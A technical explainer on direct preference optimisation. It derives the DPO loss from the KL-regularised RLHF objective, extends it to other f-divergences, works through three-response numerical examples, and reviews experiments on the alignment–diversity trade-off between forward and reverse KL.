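# Extending direct preference optimisation beyond reverse KL and pairwise comparisons

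## How DPO turns a reward problem into a loss on the policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human judgements of its answers. People see two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they marked. The older way of using such data, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that scores each answer, and then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model until its answers score well. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that a single loss, computed from the language model's own probabilities, can replace both stages and has the same optimum. Their argument relies on one penalty, the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and one kind of data, the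 pairwise comparison. Later work has changed the penalty, the data and the objective itself, and how much of the argument still holds depends on which steps the change affects.

### The objective

A prompt x is the text that the model receives, and a response y is the complete text that it returns. A policy π assigns each possible response a probability π(y|x). A language model is a policy in this sense, because the product of its probabilities for successive tokens (words or pieces of words) is the probability of the whole response. The reference policy π_ref is a fixed starting point, usually the model as it stands after supervised training on example answers. A reward r(x, y) is a number that expresses how good the response is. For each prompt, the second stage of RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

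E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where E_π is the average over responses sampled from π, and

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

This divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves probability onto responses that are rare under π_ref. It is called "reverse" KL because it averages over responses from the policy being trained, whereas forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over responses from the reference. The positive coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalises departures from the reference.

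Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty, the policy with the highest average reward collapses, putting all its probability on the single best response or on the few that tie for best. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Rafailov and colleagues add a practical reason for the penalty, which is that a learned reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

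Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under π_ref and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy has an average reward of 0.5 and no KL penalty, so its objective is 0.5. A policy that always returns the third response has a reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the reference is log 10, about 2.303. With β = 1, its objective is −0.303, which is worse than that of the untrained reference policy. The best policy lies between these two.

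### The optimal policy in closed form

One can find that policy without calculus, by rewriting the objective until it contains a single KL divergence. Taking β outside and combining the logarithms gives

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β E_π[ log( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / π(y|x) ) ].

The numerator is nearly a policy. It is never negative, but it does not sum to one over the responses. Dividing it by its sum,

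Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

turns it into one:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Putting Z(x)π*(y|x) back in place of the numerator leaves

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is a penalty for differing from π*, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof in this form for the whole sequence of steps an agent takes, and the proof does not depend on what counts as a "response".

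For the three responses with β = 1, the calculation runs as follows.

| Response | π_ref | Reward r | π_ref × exp(r) | π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.279 | −0.768 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.379 | 0.232 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.343 | 1.232 |

The fourth column sums to Z ≈ 2.154. The optimal policy has an average reward of about 1.064 and a KL penalty of about 0.297, so the objective reaches about 0.77, which is log Z. Response 2 is more probable than response 3 despite its lower reward because it started out three times as probable, and a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of response 3 only by e, about 2.72. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.5 reverses the order of responses 2 and 3, and the optimum becomes about (0.072, 0.268, 0.660).

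### From rewards to comparisons

The closed form is hard to use as it stands. Z(x) is a sum over every text that the model could produce, and even a rough estimate of it is expensive. DPO avoids the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

This reparameterisation expresses the reward in terms of its optimal policy. The first term on the right, β log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward of a policy π, and anyone with access to both models can compute it for any response.

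The unknown term β log Z(x) remains, and the form of the data removes it. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, assumes that response y₁ beats response y₂ with probability

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

In the example, response 3 beats response 2 in 73.1% of comparisons (a reward difference of 1) and beats response 1 in 88.1% (a difference of 2). Only the difference matters. Since Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response, the same β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and the subtraction removes it:

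p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( β log( π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) ).

The probability of a human label now depends on nothing but the optimal policy and the reference. The last step is to put a trainable policy π_θ in the place of π* and to choose its parameters θ so that the recorded labels are as likely as possible. With y_w for the winner of each comparison and y_l for the loser, the DPO loss is

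L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ].

Each comparison requires four log-probabilities, two from the model being trained and two from the frozen reference. DPO needs no reward network, and the model generates no text during training.

Minimising this loss should lead to π*. The reason is easiest to see for one pair that annotators compare many times. Let p be the fraction of comparisons that y₁ wins, and let u be the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂. The average loss is −p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u), which is smallest where σ(u) = p. If the labels follow Bradley–Terry, this is exactly where u equals the true reward difference. Once the differences are right for all pairs, the ratios π_θ/π_ref are right up to a common factor, which is fixed because probabilities must sum to one. In the example, differences of 1 between neighbouring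 responses make π_θ proportional to (0.6, 0.3e, 0.1e²), which is the fourth column of the table.

Each gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of β σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)), where r̂ is the implicit reward. Pairs whose implicit rewards contradict the label get a large weight, and pairs that already agree with it by a wide margin get almost none. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a loss that raised the probability of winners and lowered that of losers without this weight, the model produced meaningless text on their summarisation task.

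The DPO paper's experiments also tested how well DPO optimises the original objective. On a task of completing film reviews with positive sentiment, a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so both terms of the objective could be measured directly. Across 22 training runs with several methods, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even outperformed proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, when PPO had access to the true reward. Both methods have the same optimum, so DPO's advantage came from optimising the objective more effectively. On summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. The largest model tested had 6 billion parameters, and the paper left larger ones to future work.

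### The optimum as a posterior

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which a posterior is a prior multiplied by a likelihood and then renormalised. Korbak and colleagues treat π* as an actual posterior, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and Z(x) as the normalising constant.

For exp(r/β) to be a likelihood, it has to be the probability of something. Their appendix introduces a yes-or-no variable O, with O = 1 meaning the response is "optimal", and sets the probability of O = 1 given the response to exp(r), with β = 1. A probability cannot exceed one, so no reward may be above zero. This restriction is easy to meet when rewards have an upper limit, because subtracting a constant from every reward leaves π* unchanged. In the example, one can subtract 2, which gives rewards of −2, −1 and 0 and likelihoods of 0.135, 0.368 and 1. One can then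 sample from the posterior by drawing a response from π_ref, keeping it with probability equal to its likelihood, and otherwise discarding it and drawing again. About 29% of draws are kept, and these follow the distribution (0.279, 0.379, 0.343).

Nobody observes O, so the "evidence" in this posterior is the supposition that the response is a good one by the standard of r. The posterior is a distribution over responses, not over possible reward functions, so the spread of π* across three responses does not measure uncertainty about what people want.

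The Bayesian reading also explains where the KL penalty comes from. Variational inference is a way of approximating a posterior that is too costly to compute: one takes a family of manageable distributions and searches it for the member with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. The search maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence. Here the bound, which follows from Jensen's inequality, is

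log p(O = 1) ≥ E_π[r] − KL(π‖π_ref),

and the right-hand side is the RLHF objective with β = 1. The gap between the two sides is KL(π‖π*), the same term that appeared in the derivation of the closed form. Reinforcement learning with a reverse-KL penalty is thus variational inference, in which the trained policy is the approximation and π* the target. DPO has the same target but takes another route to it, since it maximises the likelihood of the comparisons and never evaluates the bound.

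Choosing the target and approximating it therefore become separate decisions. Hwang and colleagues use this separation to work with models whose weights they cannot change. They treat the model as the prior and train a small value function to predict future reward. They use its predictions to decide which of several parallel runs to continue, so that the surviving runs approximate samples from the posterior.

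A second consequence is that rewards add across rounds of training. If π* becomes the reference for another round with a new reward r₂ and the same β, the new optimum is proportional to π_ref exp((r + r₂)/β), exactly as if both rewards had applied at once. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes alignment in these terms, as a series of stages in which each posterior serves as the next prior. Korbak notes that the posterior is the distribution that maximises the objective, and that RLHF reaches it only "in the limit". The algebra does not settle the stronger hypothesis that policies from real training runs behave like conditioned versions of their base models.

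### Four separate properties

The derivation combines four properties that can look like a single result, but an objective can have some of them without the others.

1. A unique optimal policy exists. This follows from the rewritten objective, in which the only term that depends on π is a KL divergence with a single minimum.
2. The optimal policy determines the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. This requires π_ref to give every response a positive probability. Since exp(r/β) is never zero, π* then gives every response a positive probability too, and the logarithm of their ratio is always finite. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family of rewards differing only by such a constant contains exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref). In the example it is (−0.768, 0.232, 1.232), the original rewards less log Z.
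3. The normalising constant drops out of the loss. Two facts combine here: the constant enters the reward as an added term that is the same for every response, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards. A label on a single response would offer nothing to subtract.
4. The optimum is a posterior. Each response's probability is its prior probability times a factor that depends only on its own reward, followed by renormalisation.

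Some of these properties can hold without the others. In the example, maximising reward without any penalty still gives a unique optimum, with all the probability on response 3, but this optimum reveals only which reward is highest, not by how much. Reverse KL is one of the f-divergences, a class of measures of the difference between distributions, and replacing it with another raises the same four questions.

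### What the equivalence assumes

DPO and two-stage RLHF lead to the same policy under three conditions. First, the preference model must be correct, meaning that a single reward function generates all the labels through the Bradley–Terry formula. Second, the data must be plentiful and must connect all the responses. If nobody compares response 3 with response 1 or 2, the loss determines the ratio between the probabilities of responses 1 and 2 but not the probability of response 3. Third, the policy class (the policies the network can represent) must contain π*.

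Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. Korbak and colleagues cite annotator agreement rates of 68% and 72% in two earlier RLHF projects. Bradley–Terry allows for noisy labels, but not for groups of people who want different things. The condition on the policy class also fails. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) illustrate this with a problem that has three responses, where B is the best, A the second best and C the worst. Their policy has one adjustable parameter, which raises the probability of A only by lowering that of B. If most of the comparisons are between A and C, DPO increases the parameter to favour A over C, which also makes B less likely. The average reward falls below that of the reference policy, even with unlimited labels that follow Bradley–Terry perfectly. The paper shows that, in general, DPO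 finds the closest fit to the true reward that the policy class allows, where closeness depends on how often each pair was compared. The second stage of two-stage RLHF does not depend on these counts and cannot lower the average reward in this way.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a further condition, that π* must give the preferred response in every pair the higher probability. The running example counts against this requirement. Response 3 is better than response 2, yet π* gives it a probability of 0.343 against 0.379, so the condition fails. The reparameterisation still holds, because it equates reward differences with differences in log(π*/π_ref), regardless of which response is more probable under π*. With Bradley–Terry labels, the DPO loss is still smallest at π*. The condition fails here because the objective DPO shares with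 RLHF can leave a worse response more probable than a better one when the reference policy strongly favours the worse one. DPO reproduces that outcome because it has the same optimal policy as RLHF.

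## Replacing reverse KL with another f-divergence

An f-divergence compares two policies through the ratio of the probabilities that they give to each response. Write u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), so that u = 2 means training has doubled the probability of the response. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the divergence is

D_f(π, π_ref) = E_ref[f(u)] = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ).

The ratio u averages to one under the reference policy, so by Jensen's inequality the divergence cannot be negative. The choice of f sets the penalty for moving probability between responses. The derivative f′(u) is the marginal penalty for raising a response's probability when its ratio is u.

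In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) repeated the DPO derivation for a class of these penalties and called the resulting method f-DPO. The class includes the following.

| Penalty | f(u) | f′(u) | Limit of f′(u) as u grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | ∞ |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | log 2 |
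| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (u^(1−α) − (1 − α)u − α) / (α(α − 1)) | (1 − u^(−α))/α | 1/α |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far each policy is from the average of the two. The α-divergences form a continuous family that approaches reverse KL as α goes to 0 and forward KL as α goes to 1. In every row, f′(u) falls to −∞ as u approaches zero, as the f-DPO theorem requires. Chi-squared and total variation are also f-divergences, but their f′ stays finite at zero, so the theorem does not cover them.

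### The reward under a general penalty

For each prompt, the task is to maximise E_π[r] − β D_f(π, π_ref) over all policies whose probabilities sum to one and are never negative. The rearrangement that worked for reverse KL depended on combining two logarithms, which is not possible for other choices of f. Wang and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers instead, with λ(x) for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one and μ(y) ≥ 0 for the requirement that π(y|x) is not negative:

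L = E_π[r] − β Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(u) − λ(x)( Σ_y π(y|x) − 1 ) + Σ_y μ(y) π(y|x).

At the optimum, the derivative of L with respect to each probability is zero (the stationarity condition). The factor π_ref in front of f cancels the π_ref in the denominator of the ratio, which leaves

r(x, y) − β f′(u) − λ(x) + μ(y) = 0.

The term μ(y) is an obstacle to a DPO-style loss because it can differ between responses and so would not cancel when they are compared. Complementary slackness, another standard condition for a constrained optimum, requires that μ(y)π*(y|x) = 0. So μ(y) can be positive only if the optimal policy gives y zero probability.

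With these penalties, that cannot happen. Suppose a policy gave some response zero probability, and move a very small amount of probability to it from another response. The average reward changes at a finite rate. The penalty falls at a rate that has no limit, because f′(u) goes to −∞ at zero. A small enough move therefore always improves the objective, and the original policy was not optimal. Every response keeps some probability, every μ(y) is zero, and

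r(x, y) = β f′( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + λ(x).

Wang and colleagues require that f′ be invertible, that zero lie outside its domain, and that the reference policy give every response a positive probability. Invertibility makes f′ strictly increasing and f strictly convex, so the optimum is unique.

The multiplier λ(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison just as β log Z(x) does in DPO. This leaves the f-DPO loss,

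L_f-DPO = −E[ log σ( β f′( π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β f′( π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ].

With f′(u) = log u + 1, the loss reduces to the ordinary DPO loss because the two +1 terms cancel. The implicit reward is −β π_ref/π under forward KL and β log(2π/(π + π_ref)) under Jensen–Shannon. Each comparison needs only the four log-probabilities that DPO uses.

### Why the normalising constant has to be added

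Before they reach this result, Wang and colleagues write the optimal policy with a normalising factor, as in DPO:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) (f′)⁻¹( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

Their practical objection to this formula is that solving it for the reward leaves Z(x) inside f′, where it cancels only when the penalty is reverse KL. A more serious problem is that the formula does not describe the optimal policy for other penalties.

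Forward KL shows this. The inverse of f′(u) = −1/u is (f′)⁻¹(t) = −1/t, so after normalisation the formula makes π* proportional to π_ref/r. When rewards are positive, a higher reward therefore gives a lower probability. In the three-response example, the formula divides by zero because response 1 has a reward of 0. Adding 1 to every reward avoids that and gives (0.766, 0.191, 0.043), so the best response loses more than half of its original probability. Adding another 10 gives (0.625, 0.287, 0.088). The optimal policy cannot depend on such a shift, because adding a constant to every reward changes every policy's objective by the same amount.

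The correct formula follows from the stationarity condition with μ(y) = 0:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) (f′)⁻¹( (r(x, y) − λ(x))/β ),

where λ(x) takes the value that makes the probabilities sum to one. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, give the optimum in this form and point out that it stays the same when the reward changes by an amount that depends only on the prompt. If every reward rises by c(x), then λ(x) rises by c(x) as well, and the difference r − λ does not move.

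Reverse KL hides the distinction because the inverse of its f′ is an exponential, which turns subtraction into division:

exp( (r − λ)/β − 1 ) = exp(r/β) / exp(λ/β + 1).

The denominator is Z(x). Only reverse KL and its rescaled versions allow the constant to move outside the function in this way. In the general form, the constant sits inside the function, next to the reward, which is why it cancels in the loss.

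### The example under other penalties

Under forward KL the formula becomes π* = β π_ref/(λ − r). With β = 1, the three probabilities sum to one when

0.6/λ + 0.3/(λ − 1) + 0.1/(λ − 2) = 1.

The only solution above 2, the highest reward, is λ ≈ 2.208, which gives the policy (0.272, 0.248, 0.480). Any solution below 2 would make a probability negative. The next table compares this policy with the optima for other penalties. It uses β = 2 for Jensen–Shannon and β = 1 for all the other penalties, because the Jensen–Shannon f defined above gives half the penalty of the others for small departures from the reference.

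| Response | Reward | π_ref | Reverse KL | α = 0.5 | Jensen–Shannon | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.279 | 0.271 | 0.258 | 0.272 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.379 | 0.308 | 0.295 | 0.248 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.343 | 0.421 | 0.447 | 0.480 |
| Average reward | | 0.5 | 1.064 | 1.150 | 1.189 | 1.208 |

Computing −π_ref/π* from the forward-KL policy gives −2.208, −1.208 and −0.208. These are the true rewards minus λ, which confirms the reparameterisation.

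The best response gains more under forward KL than under reverse KL. Under reverse KL, the marginal penalty for raising a response's probability, log u + 1, keeps growing with the ratio u. Under forward KL it is −1/u, which levels off at zero. Once a response is well above its reference probability, raising it further adds almost no penalty directly, but the growing penalty for taking probability away from the other responses limits the increase. Response 2, which gains under reverse KL, loses probability under forward KL.

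In this example, the forward-KL optimum is less varied than the reverse-KL optimum, although people often describe forward KL as the penalty that keeps a model's answers varied. Entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, is 1.05 under forward KL and 1.09 under reverse KL. A weaker penalty reverses the order. At β = 0.1, forward KL gives (0.030, 0.030, 0.940), while reverse KL puts more than 99.98% on response 3. As β falls, the probability of a worse response shrinks roughly in proportion to β under forward KL and exponentially in 1/β under reverse KL. Forward KL therefore preserves some variety when the penalty is weak, but in this example that variety consists of worse responses.

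### When an optimum exists

For a finite set of responses and any of the penalties in the first table, exactly one λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. As λ(x) increases, the formula gives every response a smaller probability, and the sum falls towards zero. As λ(x) decreases, the sum grows without limit. Under reverse KL, this happens because the exponential has no upper bound. Under the other penalties, λ(x) can only fall towards the point where (r − λ)/β for the highest-reward response reaches the upper limit of f′, and the formula's value for that response grows without limit as it does so. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves that λ(x) exists and is unique for forward KL, where it lies above the highest reward.

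An infinite set of responses can break the argument. Number the responses 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let response n have reference probability 2^(−n) and reward 1 − 1/n. Rewards approach 1 but never reach it, so λ must be at least 1. Under forward KL, the total probability is largest when λ = 1, where it equals

β Σ_n n 2^(−n) = 2β.

If β is below one half, the total never reaches one. At β = 0.25, for example, the formula can assign at most half of the probability. Moving the other half further along the list always increases the expected reward, so no policy is optimal, and policies can approach the objective's upper limit but not attain it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, rule this case out by assuming that some response with positive reference probability attains the highest reward.

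Reverse KL instead requires Z(x) = E_ref[exp(r/β)] to be finite. An upper limit on the rewards guarantees this, so reverse KL has an optimum in the example for every β. If response n has reward n instead, the rewards have no upper limit, and Z(x) is finite only for β above 1/log 2, about 1.44. Forward KL then has no optimum for any β, because mixing a small fixed share of response n into the reference policy raises the average reward without limit as n grows, while the penalty stays below a fixed bound.

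Language models normally have a maximum response length, so their set of responses is finite and an optimum exists, but a similar problem remains in practice. If the example is cut to its first 20 responses, with β = 0.25, forward KL gives about 40% of the probability to response 20, which the reference policy produces about once in a million attempts. Reverse KL gives it about six chances in a million. In general, reverse KL can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. Under forward KL, the only limit is that a probability cannot exceed one. Forward KL also stays finite when a policy moves probability onto responses that the reference never produces, as Zhao and colleagues note, whereas reverse KL becomes infinite. Allowing such large shifts towards rare or unseen responses is a disadvantage, because learned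 reward models are least reliable on text unlike their training data.

The same ratio appears in bounds on how much data a learner needs. Wu and colleagues study online RLHF, in which the model collects new comparisons as it learns. They prove that one algorithm's total shortfall from the best penalised objective grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, and that another's remaining gap shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds. They describe these as the first such guarantees for general f-divergences. The logarithmic bound assumes that the true reward function is among a finite set of candidates, and it contains a constant equal to the largest value of h′/h, where h is the inverse of f′. Under reverse KL this constant is 1. Under forward KL, h′/h equals the ratio u, so the bound weakens as the policies under consideration raise any response further above its reference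 probability.

Zhao and colleagues study learning from a fixed set of prompts, responses and noisy numerical rewards. Their method needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε to come within ε of the best forward-KL objective, whereas earlier analyses of forward KL required 1/ε². Their upper bounds also grow with the largest ratio between the optimal policy and the reference.

### The f-DPO experiments

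Wang and colleagues' 2023 experiments used models that were small even then. In the first, they trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. They compared f-DPO with two versions of PPO, one that included the divergence penalty in the reward and one that treated it as a separate loss. For a given divergence from the reference, f-DPO reached higher rewards than either, although PPO had access to the classifier's scores during training. Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon made PPO unstable when the penalty was part of the reward, because they penalise improbable samples much more heavily than reverse KL, which made the combined reward hard for PPO to predict. Reverse KL produced the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest, with Jensen–Shannon in between.

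The second experiment used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia language model and Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies. To measure diversity, the researchers sampled 25 replies to each test prompt. Distinct-2, a diversity measure, is the share of two-word sequences that are different from one another.

| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
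| Reverse KL | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77 | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42 | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Wang and colleagues read these results as a trade-off between alignment and diversity, which developers can adjust by choosing a penalty. The difference in accuracy between reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon is too small to rank them. All six accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 comparisons. If so, the two penalties differ by one comparison. Jensen–Shannon's advantage in diversity also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random generation is. When the researchers raised it from 1.0 to 1.4, the reverse-KL model had the higher distinct-2 score.

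Forward KL's result is clearer, but its accuracy of 54.30% is close to the 50% that guessing would give. One possible explanation is that its gradient nearly vanishes much sooner. Suppose β = 0.1 and the winner keeps its reference probability. The gradient has almost vanished once the difference in implicit rewards reaches 10. DPO must lower the loser's log-probability by 100 to reach that difference, while forward KL needs to lower it by only 4.6, because its implicit reward −β/u drops very quickly for small u. At equal β, a model trained with forward KL may therefore stay closer to the reference, which would by itself make it less accurate and more varied. Separating this effect from that of the penalty's shape would require comparing the models at equal accuracy or equal distance from the reference.

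On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged answers to open-ended questions, f-DPO did as well as PPO or better. GPT-4 also judged the Jensen–Shannon model better than the reverse-KL model, so which penalty is best depends on which of the two measures of quality is used.

The paper also examines calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Its theorem bounds the difference in calibration error between two policies by a function of their divergence. For KL, the bound is the average of 2√(2 KL). This exceeds one, the largest possible difference, when the KL divergence is above 1/8, so the bound does not constrain calibration error for a model that training has changed substantially. In the experiments, calibration error grew during training, but it grew less with a larger β.

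### Does forward KL preserve diversity?

The usual argument for forward KL is that it is "mass-covering", while reverse KL is "mode-seeking". A mode is a peak of a distribution, such as one of several good ways to answer a question. If one fits a bell curve to a distribution with two separate peaks, minimising reverse KL places the curve over one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. Wang and colleagues use this contrast to explain why RLHF reduces the variety of a model's answers.

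GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the picture misleads when applied to a penalty. The two divergences give different fits in the picture because a bell curve cannot have two peaks. A policy flexible enough to match the target exactly would minimise both divergences by doing so. The penalty in RLHF also measures distance to the reference policy rather than to the target, so changing the penalty changes the target. Maximising the objective with a reverse-KL penalty is equivalent to minimising KL(π‖π*), but maximising it with a forward-KL penalty is not equivalent to minimising a forward KL towards any fixed target. The name "forward KL" is therefore no reason to expect mass-covering behaviour.

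Whether the optimum has several peaks then depends mostly on the rewards, the reference policy and β. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with two good responses, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0.75 but a higher reference probability. Under reverse KL, the optimum favours the first response when β is below about 0.132 and the second when β is above it. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two responses with equal reference probability about 10^43 times as probable as the other. Changing the training algorithm cannot produce variety when the target distribution is this concentrated.

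The optimal policy gives two responses with equal rewards the same relative probabilities as the reference policy does. GX-Chen and colleagues show this for both directions of KL. It also holds for every penalty in the first table, because the general formula r = β f′(u) + λ gives responses with equal rewards the same ratio u. If a mathematics problem has two correct solutions and the reference model produces one a hundred times as often as the other, the optimal policy does too, whatever the value of β.

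*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) still attributes the loss of variety in reasoning models to the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL, and proposes an approximation to forward KL as the remedy. Because the divergence there is between the policy and the target, the proposal changes how training approaches the optimum but not the optimum itself. That can matter in practice. In a small experiment with categorical distributions, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found that minimising reverse KL could move probability onto only some of the target's likely categories within a few gradient steps, even though the model could represent the whole target. The analysis by GX-Chen and colleagues does not rule out such an effect, since real training stops long before it reaches the optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement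 Learning* (2026) agrees with GX-Chen and colleagues on the cause, attributing the pressure towards a single outcome to the maximisation of average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give the most favourable recent evidence for forward KL in *The Choice of Divergence*. They trained models by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, and measured Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that has lost alternative solutions tends to do worse on this measure even when its single best answer improves. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training to write database queries. Bird is the benchmark the model was trained for, Spider is a query benchmark from other domains, and the last column averages Pass@k over six sets of mathematics problems.

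| Training | Bird, one answer (%) | Bird, Pass@16 (%) | Spider, Pass@16 (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| No penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |

The direction of KL made no visible difference to Pass@16 on the training task, but forward KL preserved far more of the model's original ability on other tasks. When Li and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, forward KL also achieved a higher average Pass@k than reverse KL, with 54.44 against 49.64 for Llama and 70.39 against 68.01 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

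Unlike an ordinary penalty, their method applies the forward-KL term only to prompts that the starting model already answers reliably (correct in at least six of eight attempts for Llama), and estimates it from correct answers that the starting model gave before training. Minimising the term therefore trains the model to reproduce its own earlier correct answers, and the gains may come from this rehearsal as much as from the divergence. A Jensen–Shannon variant, applied to all the prompts, raised Pass@16 on Bird to 76.6%, above the untrained model, but lowered single-answer accuracy to 57.4%. The f-DPO experiments showed the same kind of trade-off.

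Other comparisons of forward and reverse KL have given mixed results. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, and suggests that forward KL kept entropy too high. Forward KL did significantly better in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), but the penalty there kept the model close to a filtered version of its current policy rather than to a fixed reference.

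The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contradicts the usual expectation about forgetting. It argues that under reverse KL, a policy with several modes can shift one towards the target and leave the older ones alone, while fitting by forward KL pulls probability away from the older modes. This argument concerns divergence from the target, as in supervised training on examples, whereas Li and colleagues penalise divergence from the starting model, so it does not conflict directly with their results.

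Coding errors also mean that an experiment labelled "reverse KL" may have tested something else. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that the published pseudocode of several well-known methods computes the gradient of the KL penalty incorrectly. One of these is GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, which GX-Chen and colleagues note may have been estimating forward KL by accident.

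GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead of the penalty. They pick one good response that is already probable under the reference policy and give every other response above a quality threshold a bonus for being less probable than that one. Under reverse KL, the bonus is exactly large enough to make all the good responses equally probable at the optimum. In their experiments with language models and with models that design molecules, the change improved quality and diversity, and worked with either direction of KL.

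## Penalties that let the optimum drop responses entirely

Under chi-squared and total variation, f′ stays finite at zero, so the optimal policy can give some responses zero probability. The f-DPO theorem of Wang and colleagues therefore excludes both penalties, and Wu and colleagues keep the same restriction in their analysis. Chi-squared is still worth studying because it measures how heavily a policy relies on responses that the preference data hardly cover.

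### When a response reaches zero probability

Let f(u) = (u − 1)²/2, so that f′(u) = u − 1 and f′(0) = −1. (Some authors leave out the half, which has the same effect as doubling β.) The stationarity condition becomes

r(x, y) = β(u − 1) + λ(x) − μ(y).

Moving a little probability back onto a dropped response now reduces the penalty at a finite rate, which is βu when the probability comes from a response with ratio u. If the dropped response's reward is low enough, this reduction does not make up for the lost reward. Its probability then stays at zero, and its multiplier μ(y) can be positive.

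The three-response example has reference probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and rewards (0, 1, 2). With β = 1, λ equals the reference policy's average reward of 0.5, and the ratios u are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so the optimum is (0.30, 0.45, 0.25). Every multiplier μ(y) is zero, and the implicit rewards β(u − 1) are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which are the true rewards minus 0.5.

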